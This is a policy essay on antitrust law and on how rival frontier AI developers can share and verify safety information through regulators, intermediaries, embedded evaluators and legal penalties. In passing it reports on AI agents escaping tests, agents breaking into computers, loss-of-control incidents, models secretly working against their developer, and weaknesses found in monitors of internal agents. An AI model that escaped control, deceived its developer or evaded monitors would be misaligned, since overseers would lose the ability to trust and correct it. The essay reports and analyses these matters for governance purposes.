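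In March 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, promised clearer guidance on collaborations (Eichelberger, 2026, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*). That year the agencies also opened a joint public inquiry into the subject. In its response, the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, asked for guidance that would explicitly cover AI standards and safety testing.

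By September the Justice Department was also considering updating the cybersecurity statement to cover AI. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said so at an event in New York, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Such an update would make vulnerability reports safer to exchange. It would help less with test results on unreleased models unless it covered them explicitly.

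### The Banks–Schiff proposal

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed a new antitrust exemption in July 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Congressional Record of 13 July contains the full text. The exemption would cover the risk that AI will help somebody make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, disrupt critical infrastructure, or escape the control of those responsible for it. It would also cover AI that improves itself in ways that could lead to these dangers, as well as theft of models and dangerous AI development by hostile countries.

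The amendment would let companies exchange information about these risks in good faith, provided that all but an "insubstantial part" of it was exchanged exclusively for security. A company that received information would also need internal controls to limit other uses of it. Companies could not use this part of the exemption to fix prices, divide markets, organise boycotts or exchange information about prices or costs.

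Another part of the amendment would let companies coordinate delays or limits on developing and releasing AI. They would first have to give the Attorney General written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. The text does not require approval, so the companies could apparently go ahead without an answer.

Of the four messages, the exemption would fairly clearly cover a dangerous vulnerability or incident. It would probably also cover an alarming test result on an unreleased model, because the definition of risk includes development and testing. But sharing a result that revealed much about the product's commercial strengths might not meet the exclusive-purpose requirement. Sharing a release date would be safest as part of a coordinated delay that the Attorney General already knew about.

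Companies would still have some reason for caution. The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for security. An exemption from US law also would not protect it in Europe.

The proposal had made little visible progress by late 2026. Representative Bob Latta had offered the same two-part exemption in the House in June, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. The Senate amendment was "ordered to lie on the table", meaning senators had not voted on it but could take it up later. On 23 July, Schiff and Banks introduced a separate bill, S. 5105, which went to the Judiciary Committee, according to WTFVote's *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws*. A statement from the Office of Senator Banks (2026) includes quotes of support from the software industry. The bill would still let the Attorney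 General ask a court to stop harmful conduct, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation.

In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence bill. In mid-November, antitrust experts were still debating whether Congress should create one. If Congress does not pass S. 5105 before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

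### A lawsuit over public statements

Rival leaders endorsed versions of Amodei's call for slower AI progress within hours of its publication on 12 September 2026 (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, September 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

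The subscribers face a serious obstacle because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to support a lawsuit without facts that suggest an agreement. Each chief executive could have endorsed the essay because he agreed with it. But OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said publicly that the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers could argue that this gave the companies an opportunity to reach an agreement in private, though it does not prove that they did.

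A company can also face antitrust action over its public statements, even without any agreement. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a call with investors to invite its only major competitor to end a price war. The FTC can treat such an invitation as an unfair method of competition even if the competitor never accepts. A general plea for caution is much less specific than what Valassis said. A developer would probably run a greater risk by publicly offering to delay its next model for an exact period, on stated terms, if a named rival did the same.

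*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did too. Rivals could more easily judge whether Anthropic had kept this pledge if it named the developers, the conditions and the length of the pause. But those details would also make the pledge look more like an offer, which makes it harder to build trust this way.

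An antitrust lawsuit may discourage useful disclosures even if it fails. Suppose an exchange of test results would be worth $10 million to a developer, and its lawyers see a 2% chance of losing a lawsuit over $500 million in harm to customers. A court would triple the damages, so the expected loss would be $30 million, before legal fees. A company that considered only its own interests would refuse the exchange. The public might still benefit, since much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people outside the company.

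### Who wants an exemption

Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination on pacing were "legally challenging" and would need government support, possibly through mediation or antitrust waivers. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for an exemption, according to the Associated Press. Lehane cited the airline industry as a precedent for competitors helping each other with safety. These positions are compatible if OpenAI meant sharing safety information and Amodei meant joint limits on development. Sharing vulnerabilities carries little legal risk even without an exemption, while an agreement to slow down might be illegal.

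Current antitrust officials were unenthusiastic. Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Woodward invited any AI developer with a concern to meet him, but said on 17 September that none had asked. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, as Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That is a much larger request than permission to share incident reports.

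Former Biden administration officials agreed with their successors on this. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, argued that existing laws applied to dangerous AI products. Jonathan Kanter, the former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies did not need to coordinate to make their products safe, and that antitrust law did not prohibit legitimate safety work anyway. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that lawmakers and some smaller technology companies also worried that an exemption would strengthen the largest developers.

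Kanter's first point is persuasive when a developer can fix the hazard in its own product, but less so when a company, like the labs in the early-warning model, will act only if it expects its rivals to act too.

Felstead agrees with the officials that most safety collaboration would probably survive a challenge in court, but thinks uncertainty discourages companies from trying it. He suspects this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. The companies may have had other reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, so the example is weak evidence. He favours new guidance and a narrow exemption for sharing risk information, but opposes a general exemption for AI companies.

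Felstead considers joint pauses the hardest case. Courts might treat a pause as a restriction on output, and might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, but the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. A court might view catastrophic AI risks differently, but developers cannot count on it. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at specified levels of danger, because a company that obeys such a law is not conspiring with its competitors.

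In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI capabilities needed special protection. In *AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that the *Professional Engineers* decision might prevent agencies from weighing safety against harm to competition, but still preferred guidance to a law because guidance is easier to correct. At least one thought explicit coordination required an exemption or guidance.

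The Chamber published selected answers without names, so they don't show what experts in general think. It also asked about slowing down, which is legally much riskier than reporting a danger. An expert who opposed an exemption for slowing down might well see no legal problem with reporting a danger.

Guidance would probably be enough for sharing vulnerabilities and most incident reports. It would be less reliable for joint delays because it does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, though courts may find it persuasive. The officials' fear that established developers will use cooperation to keep out competitors is also more serious for delays. Companies outside the agreement gain little from the established developers' delay if those developers have persuaded the government to make everyone else wait too.

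### When legal safeguards hide a false report

Companies usually reduce antitrust risk by delaying the information they share, combining it with other companies' information, and sending it through a third party. Each of these steps can also make it harder for rivals to test whether a report is true. The cartels that compared sales reports needed recent figures from named companies because those figures let a company see what a particular competitor was doing. Antitrust authorities distrust exchanges of such figures for the same reason.

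Combining reports does the most damage. Suppose five developers each test the same 12 training techniques, half of which are hazardous. As in the earlier example, a careful developer classifies each technique correctly 95% of the time and a careless one 60%, with independent errors. A third party publishes only how many of the five found each technique hazardous. If all five are careful, they will disagree on roughly three of the 12 techniques on average. If one is careless, they will disagree on roughly six. The careful developers may suspect a problem, but they cannot tell who is responsible.

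The careless developer is much easier to identify if the disclosures name each developer. On average, it would be in the minority on nearly five of the 12 techniques, and each careful developer on fewer than one. Rivals could then ask the careless developer for its test logs or stop sharing with it. If they have only the totals, they must either tolerate the problem or end the whole exchange, which would punish the careful developers too.

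The old safety zone would have made comparison even harder. An exchange needed at least five contributors to qualify, so three leading developers would have had to find at least two others or go without the zone's protection. If the others had much weaker models, their results would have revealed little about dangers that appear only in the most capable ones.

Delay usually does less harm to honesty. In the earlier example, a developer gained 2 by lying and had an expected loss of 4.5 if rivals could discover the lie after one period. If a period is a quarter, a delay of another three months reduces this loss to 4.05, which still deters the lie. Lying would become worthwhile only if the delay grew to two years.

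More seriously, rivals cannot act on the information during the delay. A three-month wait would make many vulnerability reports useless, since attackers might exploit the weakness throughout. Fortunately, antitrust law gives the least reason to delay these reports. Delay does more harm to an agreement on pacing, because it gives a developer longer to race ahead secretly before its rivals respond.

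Developers can often protect competition better by removing commercial details from a report than by removing names. A report could identify the developer, the test and whether the model crossed a danger threshold, but leave out the training method, the cost and the planned release. Rivals would still get much of the information they need for comparison, but not the exact score. If the threshold were 50%, developers whose models scored 49% and 10% would both report a pass. A rival that later tested the first model and got 52% could not tell whether the report was false or the original score was just below the threshold.

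A developer could share its exact score in a sealed report. It would send rivals the encrypted results before release, as in the scheme to stop developers copying each other, and give them the key once the model was on sale. Rivals would learn nothing about the product while it was secret, and much of the information would no longer be commercially sensitive by the time they opened the report. They could then check the score against the public model. The developer should promise the key upon release rather than on a set date, because a date might reveal its schedule. But rivals couldn't read the report before release, so the developer would need to send a separate message about an alarming result.

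Another compromise is for a third party to compare the full reports and tell rivals only when something is wrong. The rivals then have to trust the third party's judgement instead of testing the evidence themselves. This could also create legal risk if the third party's messages controlled what the companies did. Felstead considers a scheme in which developers promise a common auditor that they will pause whenever a rival's model fails a safety test. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement between the companies, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output.

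Felstead observes that notification, verification and penalties make a pause more effective, but also help to prove that competitors have an agreement. Penalties could create legal risk even when developers only exchange information. If four developers jointly refused to deal with a fifth that had lied, the fifth might accuse them of a boycott, which the information-sharing part of the Banks–Schiff exemption would not permit. It would be safer for each developer to decide for itself whether to keep sharing, though one that expected the others to forgive the liar might hesitate to stop sharing on its own.

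Like trade secrecy, legal uncertainty gives a dishonest developer an excuse for withholding a result. Rivals can weaken this excuse by proposing a precise format for the exchange and asking the developer to join them in requesting a business review letter. In such a letter, the Justice Department states how it would probably respond to a planned collaboration. A developer that really fears a lawsuit has a reason to agree, though it may still worry about private plaintiffs, whom the letter would not bind. If it refuses to join the request, its rivals have more reason to suspect that antitrust law is not the main obstacle.

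## How third parties and legal penalties make statements more believable

An intermediary, a third party that collects or passes on rivals' reports, can hide who made a report, compare reports from several companies, or check whether a report is true. It may help even if it checks nothing. In Goltsman and Pavlov's example, a firm that lied to the third party missed an announcement it wanted to hear. Aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry have used intermediaries for decades, though often under conditions that AI developers don't share.

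### Hiding who made a mistake

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. NASA's staff remove identifying details before adding reports to a public database. The FAA does not use the reports to punish anyone, except for accidents and crimes. It also waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and has had no other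 violation in the previous five years. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

Pilots, like companies, seldom gain by reporting errors they didn't make, but they have a reason to describe a deliberate violation as unintentional, because the waiver covers only unintentional ones. Pilots also choose what to report, so NASA cannot tell how common a problem is from the number of reports.

Anonymous reports, like combined totals, can alert rivals to a hazard but don't show them which developers to trust. It would also be hard to keep an AI developer anonymous, because only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, whereas the people who report to NASA are individuals among hundreds of thousands of pilots, controllers and mechanics. Anyone in the field could probably identify the company from a report that a swarm of agents had escaped from a test. Anonymity might work better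 for employees of AI developers, who, like pilots, see mistakes up close and fear for their careers.

### Comparing records that nobody wrote by hand

Since 2007 American airlines have also pooled data from flight recorders through a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs the database. An airline can compare its rate of unstable landings, for example, with the industry average, but cannot see a named competitor's rate. The FAA has agreed not to use the data for punishment. Participating airlines operate about 99% of American commercial flights.

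Flight recorders solve much of the honesty problem in aviation because they record events on every flight, whether or not the crew wants to report them. An airline would have to tamper with its data to hide a problem. AI developers log what their models do, but each developer decides what to log, and no common recorder exists. Airlines also have many comparable events to study because they fly similar aircraft millions of times a year.

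American airlines became much safer over this period, but pooled data can explain only part of the improvement. The industry and the FAA estimated that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, mostly before the database existed. From February 2009 until January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one passenger.

An army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. Accident investigators then found 15,214 occasions in existing records since October 2021 when a helicopter and an airliner had come close to each other near that airport. In 85 of them, the two were less than about 450 metres apart horizontally and 60 metres vertically. The records were accurate, but nobody with the power to change the routes had acted on them in time.

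### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

American nuclear utilities went further and let an intermediary inspect them. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant. Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the operators' belief that another bad accident at any plant could ruin them all.

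Every year or two, a team that included staff from other utilities spent about two weeks at each plant, watched people work, and graded the plant. INPO kept the grades from the public, but at an annual meeting its president showed the utilities' chief executives how their plants compared. An executive whose plant got a poor grade had to face other executives who knew what a good plant looked like and had a stake in how well his was run.

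Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to about one by the early 1990s. New federal rules and better training requirements also followed the accident, so the drop does not measure INPO's effect alone.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how much INPO depended on the government. INPO inspectors criticised the plant for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plans were inadequate, and the company's top executives left soon afterwards. Rees argues that peer pressure worked partly because utilities knew the regulator could step in.

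The utilities' common insurer also required its customers to belong to INPO, so a utility that refused inspection risked losing its cover. Federal law makes every reactor operator contribute to compensation if the damages from an accident at any plant exceed that plant's own insurance. AI developers have no such common insurer and do not have to pay for each other's disasters. If they had to pay, each would have a financial reason to demand that the others let inspectors in.

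The utilities also had less to hide from each other than AI developers do. Most of them sold electricity in separate regions, so an engineer from another utility could tour the control room without learning how to take its customers. A visitor from a rival AI developer might learn how to improve a competing model. Inspectors of AI developers would therefore have to come from outside the industry, which makes it harder to find people who understand what they see.

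### A code of conduct without inspection

The American chemical industry adopted a code without inspections or punishments. Manufacturers launched the Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main trade association required its members to follow the code, but members reported their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

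King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the programme's members with non-members using toxic emissions data from 1987 to 1996, which companies were legally required to report to the government. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. A company with a poor record could join and benefit from the programme's reputation while changing little. King and Lenox concluded that industries have difficulty regulating themselves without explicit sanctions.

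Later results were more mixed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) found that membership in the programme raised plants' toxic emissions by about 16%, but in a separate study they found that it substantially reduced accidents. A plausible explanation is that an explosion harms the company that causes it, while much of the harm from pollution falls on others. By analogy, a voluntary AI code might work better against theft of a developer's own model than against dangers that fall mostly on the public.

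Researchers could measure Responsible Care's effects only because the government required all large plants, members or not, to report emissions. There is no comparable public data on AI developers' safety, so an ineffective AI code of conduct could keep its good reputation much longer.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main channel between rival AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The six members are the four founders, Amazon and Meta, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). xAI and the Chinese developers are not members.

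The agreement lets members share three kinds of information: vulnerabilities, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards; threats, such as signs that somebody is trying to steal or manipulate a model; and "capabilities of concern", which include help with biological weapons, hacking and the ability to act autonomously. The published list does not mention pledges, release dates or whether a developer is slowing down. Antitrust law is an obvious reason to leave out the last two.

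These kinds of information differ in how easily a rival can check them. A report of a shared vulnerability is nearly verifiable, because a member that receives the prompt can try it on its own model within minutes. But a report that a secret model has a dangerous capability is cheap talk unless the sender adds evidence.

Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety purposes, such as improving safeguards, running safety tests and responding to incidents. Agreeing beforehand on how to respond to bad news made pairs much more honest in Wilson and Vespa's experiment, and this rule is one such agreement. However, a company can hardly check how its competitors use its information, so it also has to trust them to follow the rule.

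The Forum mainly provides legal protection and a secure channel. Its public descriptions don't mention any power to inspect a member, check a report or punish a false one. In that respect it is closer to early Responsible Care than to INPO. Its defenders could fairly argue that engineers sharing information about ways to defeat safeguards need speed more than inspection.

Outsiders can learn little about how much members use the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes early briefings in which the Forum helped notify researchers at other companies about safeguard failures that Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's reports on misuse. These briefings concerned published material, so they don't show that members were willing to share secrets.

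The Frontier Model Forum published its next update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, in February 2026. It reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and that this had helped them improve their security. It did not give the number of reports, an example of a danger averted or a breakdown by company. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether all six companies contribute information or some only receive it, as the smaller sugar refiners hoped to do in 1929. Members presumably know. NASA's system shows that an intermediary can publish counts and even whole reports without revealing who sent them.

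### The exchange about copied models

The best-known use of the Forum concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a more capable model's answers. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors who did this without permission, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The story relied largely on unnamed sources, though OpenAI confirmed that it took part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington research institute, treated the exchange as an announced plan, which overstates how much the companies had said publicly.

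The three companies had good reasons to be honest with each other. All of them lose customers to cheap copies, and US officials put the cost to American developers at billions of dollars a year, according to a person familiar with their estimate. A company that reports a suspicious pattern of queries wants its rivals to recognise it too, because a copier they block has fewer models to learn from. In the biased-sender model, this means that the sender's bias, *b*, is close to zero. The rivals can also search their own logs for the pattern.

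For the same reason, the exchange is weak evidence that the companies would share news that embarrasses them. A developer risks little by reporting an attack by a foreign competitor, and the report supports its case for government protection. It would risk more by admitting that its own agents broke into somebody's computers. Even this exchange remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed.

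### Proposals for a sharing centre and a standards body

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed a wider channel, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center led by the Department of Homeland Security, through which companies could warn each other and the government about threats. Banks, power companies and hospitals already have such centres for cyberattacks. In February 2026 a senior official at the government's cybersecurity agency said there was no timeline for creating the AI centre.

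Security researchers have supported the idea. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends such a centre so that developers and national security agencies can exchange intelligence about attempts to tamper with models. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked possible projects. They put better sharing of information and incidents second in importance, after a national strategy to deter attacks on AI, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but those companies would gain more from some of its other recommendations.

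The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress in June 2026 that building on existing channels would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. He also asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). His preference is unsurprising, since he runs one of the existing channels, but his argument has some force because trust between particular people takes time to build.

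A government centre would have an advantage over the Forum, because knowingly lying to a federal agency about something important is a crime, even if the speaker volunteered the information. If developers sent the same report to the centre and to each other, a false one could lead to prosecution. But that threat might make companies share less. The Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if taking part exposes them to regulatory duties, which is the problem the FAA had with pilots in 1975.

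In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The three hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). It would set standards for safety tests and incident reports and certify outside auditors.

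Their model is FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under the supervision of a federal agency. Most brokerage firms must belong to FINRA by law, and it can fine or expel them. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order to provide it didn't win enough support in the administration. Nobody has set out what powers the new body would have over its members. If it can't punish them, Responsible Care's record is a better guide to its prospects than FINRA's.

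### Evaluators inside the companies

The proposal closest to INPO's inspections is to place independent evaluators inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

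In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to the access its own risk assessors have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted information.

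Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing part of Anthropic's risk report, is in a lower tier whose members need the company's approval to publish. The problem with Accenture's evaluators is their business ties to Anthropic, which pays for their work and already had a partnership with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should hold this role while doing other significant business with the same developer.

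In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Their tasks are narrow. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice.

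Critics pointed out that the pilot offered much less than Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called it much more restrictive, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could often approve the research teams' members and choose which staff they spoke to. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A rival needs that check more than any other before it relies on a pledge.

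Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, however, Apollo may say so. Suppose that 10% of developers have something serious to hide and refuse 90% of the time, while the rest refuse 10% of the time for legitimate reasons. Learning of a refusal should then raise a reader's estimate of the chance of a serious problem from 10% to 50%. Trade secrecy makes a company's silence less suspicious, and the right to report refusals restores some of that suspicion.

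METR's earlier work did not always have this protection. In its pilot assessment in early 2026, METR offered the four companies a "silent exit option", which let them withdraw without publicity. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. This probably helped persuade four competitors to take part. But rivals would want those comparisons, and an evaluator that has seen inside several companies is better placed than anyone to make them. METR (2026) also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

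Access is also of little use without enough time. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face hack spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Researchers have learned more from longer visits. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and discovered several new weaknesses. In a similar three-week test at OpenAI, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research found more weaknesses. Companies that only wanted to look safe would have had little reason to allow these tests, so the published weaknesses are moderately good evidence of candour.

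AI companies can still refuse inspections, which a nuclear plant could not realistically do. Brundage and colleagues found that even the best outside assessments of AI lacked features standard in older industries. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will narrow the gap. From January 2028, it will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). Rivals will then have at least one mandatory outside document about each large developer.

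### What a penalty adds to a promise

A legal penalty can turn cheap talk into a costly signal by making a lie expensive, even if no evidence changes hands. The honesty condition for repeated dealings shows how large the penalty must be. Let *q* be the chance that a court or regulator proves the lie, *M* the number of periods this takes, and *F* the penalty. Honesty is then at least as good as lying if

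*g* ≤ *p* × *d*ᴸ × *l*/(1 − *d*) + *q* × *d*ᴹ × *F*.

In one row of the earlier table, the developer gained 2 from a lie and had an expected loss of only 0.43, because rivals had a 10% chance of discovering the lie after eight periods. If a regulator has the same chance of proving the lie and takes as long, the penalty must be about 36 to deter it, or 18 times the developer's gain. If an evaluator inside the company instead raised the chance of discovery to 50% and cut the delay to one period, the expected loss of cooperation would be 4.5, which is enough to deter the lie without a fine. Fines are therefore a poor substitute for inspection when lies are hard to find.

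California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the law that deals most directly with safety disclosures. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also follow its published safety framework and may not mislead anyone about whether it does. Its published commitments are therefore close to legal duties, although it can revise the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

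The law also requires developers to report certain serious incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It protects employees who report certain dangers, which makes lies more likely to be discovered.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can seek it. That sum alone would not deter a developer that could bring forward $50 million in sales with a false reassurance, even if it were certain to pay, though it might lose more from a public finding that it had lied. The law also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This protects honest developers whose tests were wrong, but it also lets dishonest ones claim they made a mistake.

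California is willing to take a leading developer to court. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face hack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Such a case can help rivals whatever its outcome, because a court can force a company to hand over internal records. If those records become public, rivals can compare them with what the company said at the time.

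Consumer-protection law is broader but less precise. The Federal Trade Commission can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, and states have similar laws. Falsely claiming on a product page that a model passed a safety test could qualify. A competitor can also sue under a federal law, the Lanham Act, over false advertising that harms its business, but only for claims made to the market.

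Securities law may soon matter most, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares to the public. It prohibits materially false statements in connection with buying or selling shares, and it applies to private companies too. Once a company goes public, investors can sue over a false statement in its offering documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Companies can owe far more than under SB 53. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle charges that, after two crashes of its 737 MAX, it had misled investors about the plane's safety. But the settlement came nearly four years after the first crash, and a rival might have to decide sooner than that whether to trust an AI developer.

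Securities law also covers some misleading selections of true facts. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the main federal anti-fraud rule punishes half-truths but not pure silence. A developer that published three harmless results out of ten and implied there were no others could therefore be liable, while one that published nothing might not be. Courts also tend to dismiss vague claims such as "we take safety seriously", so a cautious lawyer will advise a company to make fewer or vaguer statements. Penalties can make the remaining statements more believable while leaving rivals with less information.

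The table shows which statements these laws cover. The entries for private messages are inferred from the general rules, because no court appears to have ruled on a false safety disclosure from one AI developer to another.

| Law | Public statement | Report to an authority | Private message to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, about catastrophic risk | Yes | Possibly, because the ban is not limited to public statements |
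| Federal law on false statements to the government | Generally no | Yes, to a federal agency | No |
| Consumer-protection law | Yes, if it misleads customers | Rarely | Rarely |
| Securities law | Yes, if it matters to investors | Yes, in filings for investors | Only in connection with buying or selling shares |
| Fraud and contract law | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes, if the rival relied on it and suffered a loss |

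A private message is thus the least protected kind of statement. Even if SB 53 covers it, the attorney general would first have to learn about it, and the rival that received it may not want to reveal the correspondence. The rival could sue for fraud, but it would have to prove that the sender knowingly lied and that the lie cost it money. The loss might be hard to measure if the rival only slowed down.

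Developers could deal with part of this problem by contract. They could promise that their reports are true to the best of their knowledge, let an independent arbitrator see the evidence in a dispute, and agree on damages in advance. American courts enforce such damages only if they are a reasonable estimate of the loss, so the developers could not simply choose a sum large enough to deter false reports.

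More simply, the rival can ask the developer to repeat its private statement in a public document or a report to a regulator, where a lie carries a penalty. An honest developer may refuse because the statement contains trade secrets or would help attackers. But if a developer can remove those details and still refuses, the rival has reason to wonder whether it would stand by the statement under threat of a penalty.

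## What AI developers have told each other and how it held up

Since 2023, the leading AI developers have made many safety promises and admissions in public, and a few directly to each other. Some of these statements later proved accurate, but that alone does not show that rivals trusted them. A rival shows trust only when it changes what it does because of a statement it cannot check.

### Promises from 2023 and 2024

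In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed later. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed checklist, giving credit only for what a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

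A zero means only that a company had published no evidence of good security, so a rival reading the scores could not tell a company with excellent secret defences from one with no defences.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies' safety practices in its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*. Independent experts judged the companies on 33 indicators, using public documents and a survey. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. The grades measure how good a company's practices look, not whether the company kept its commitments.

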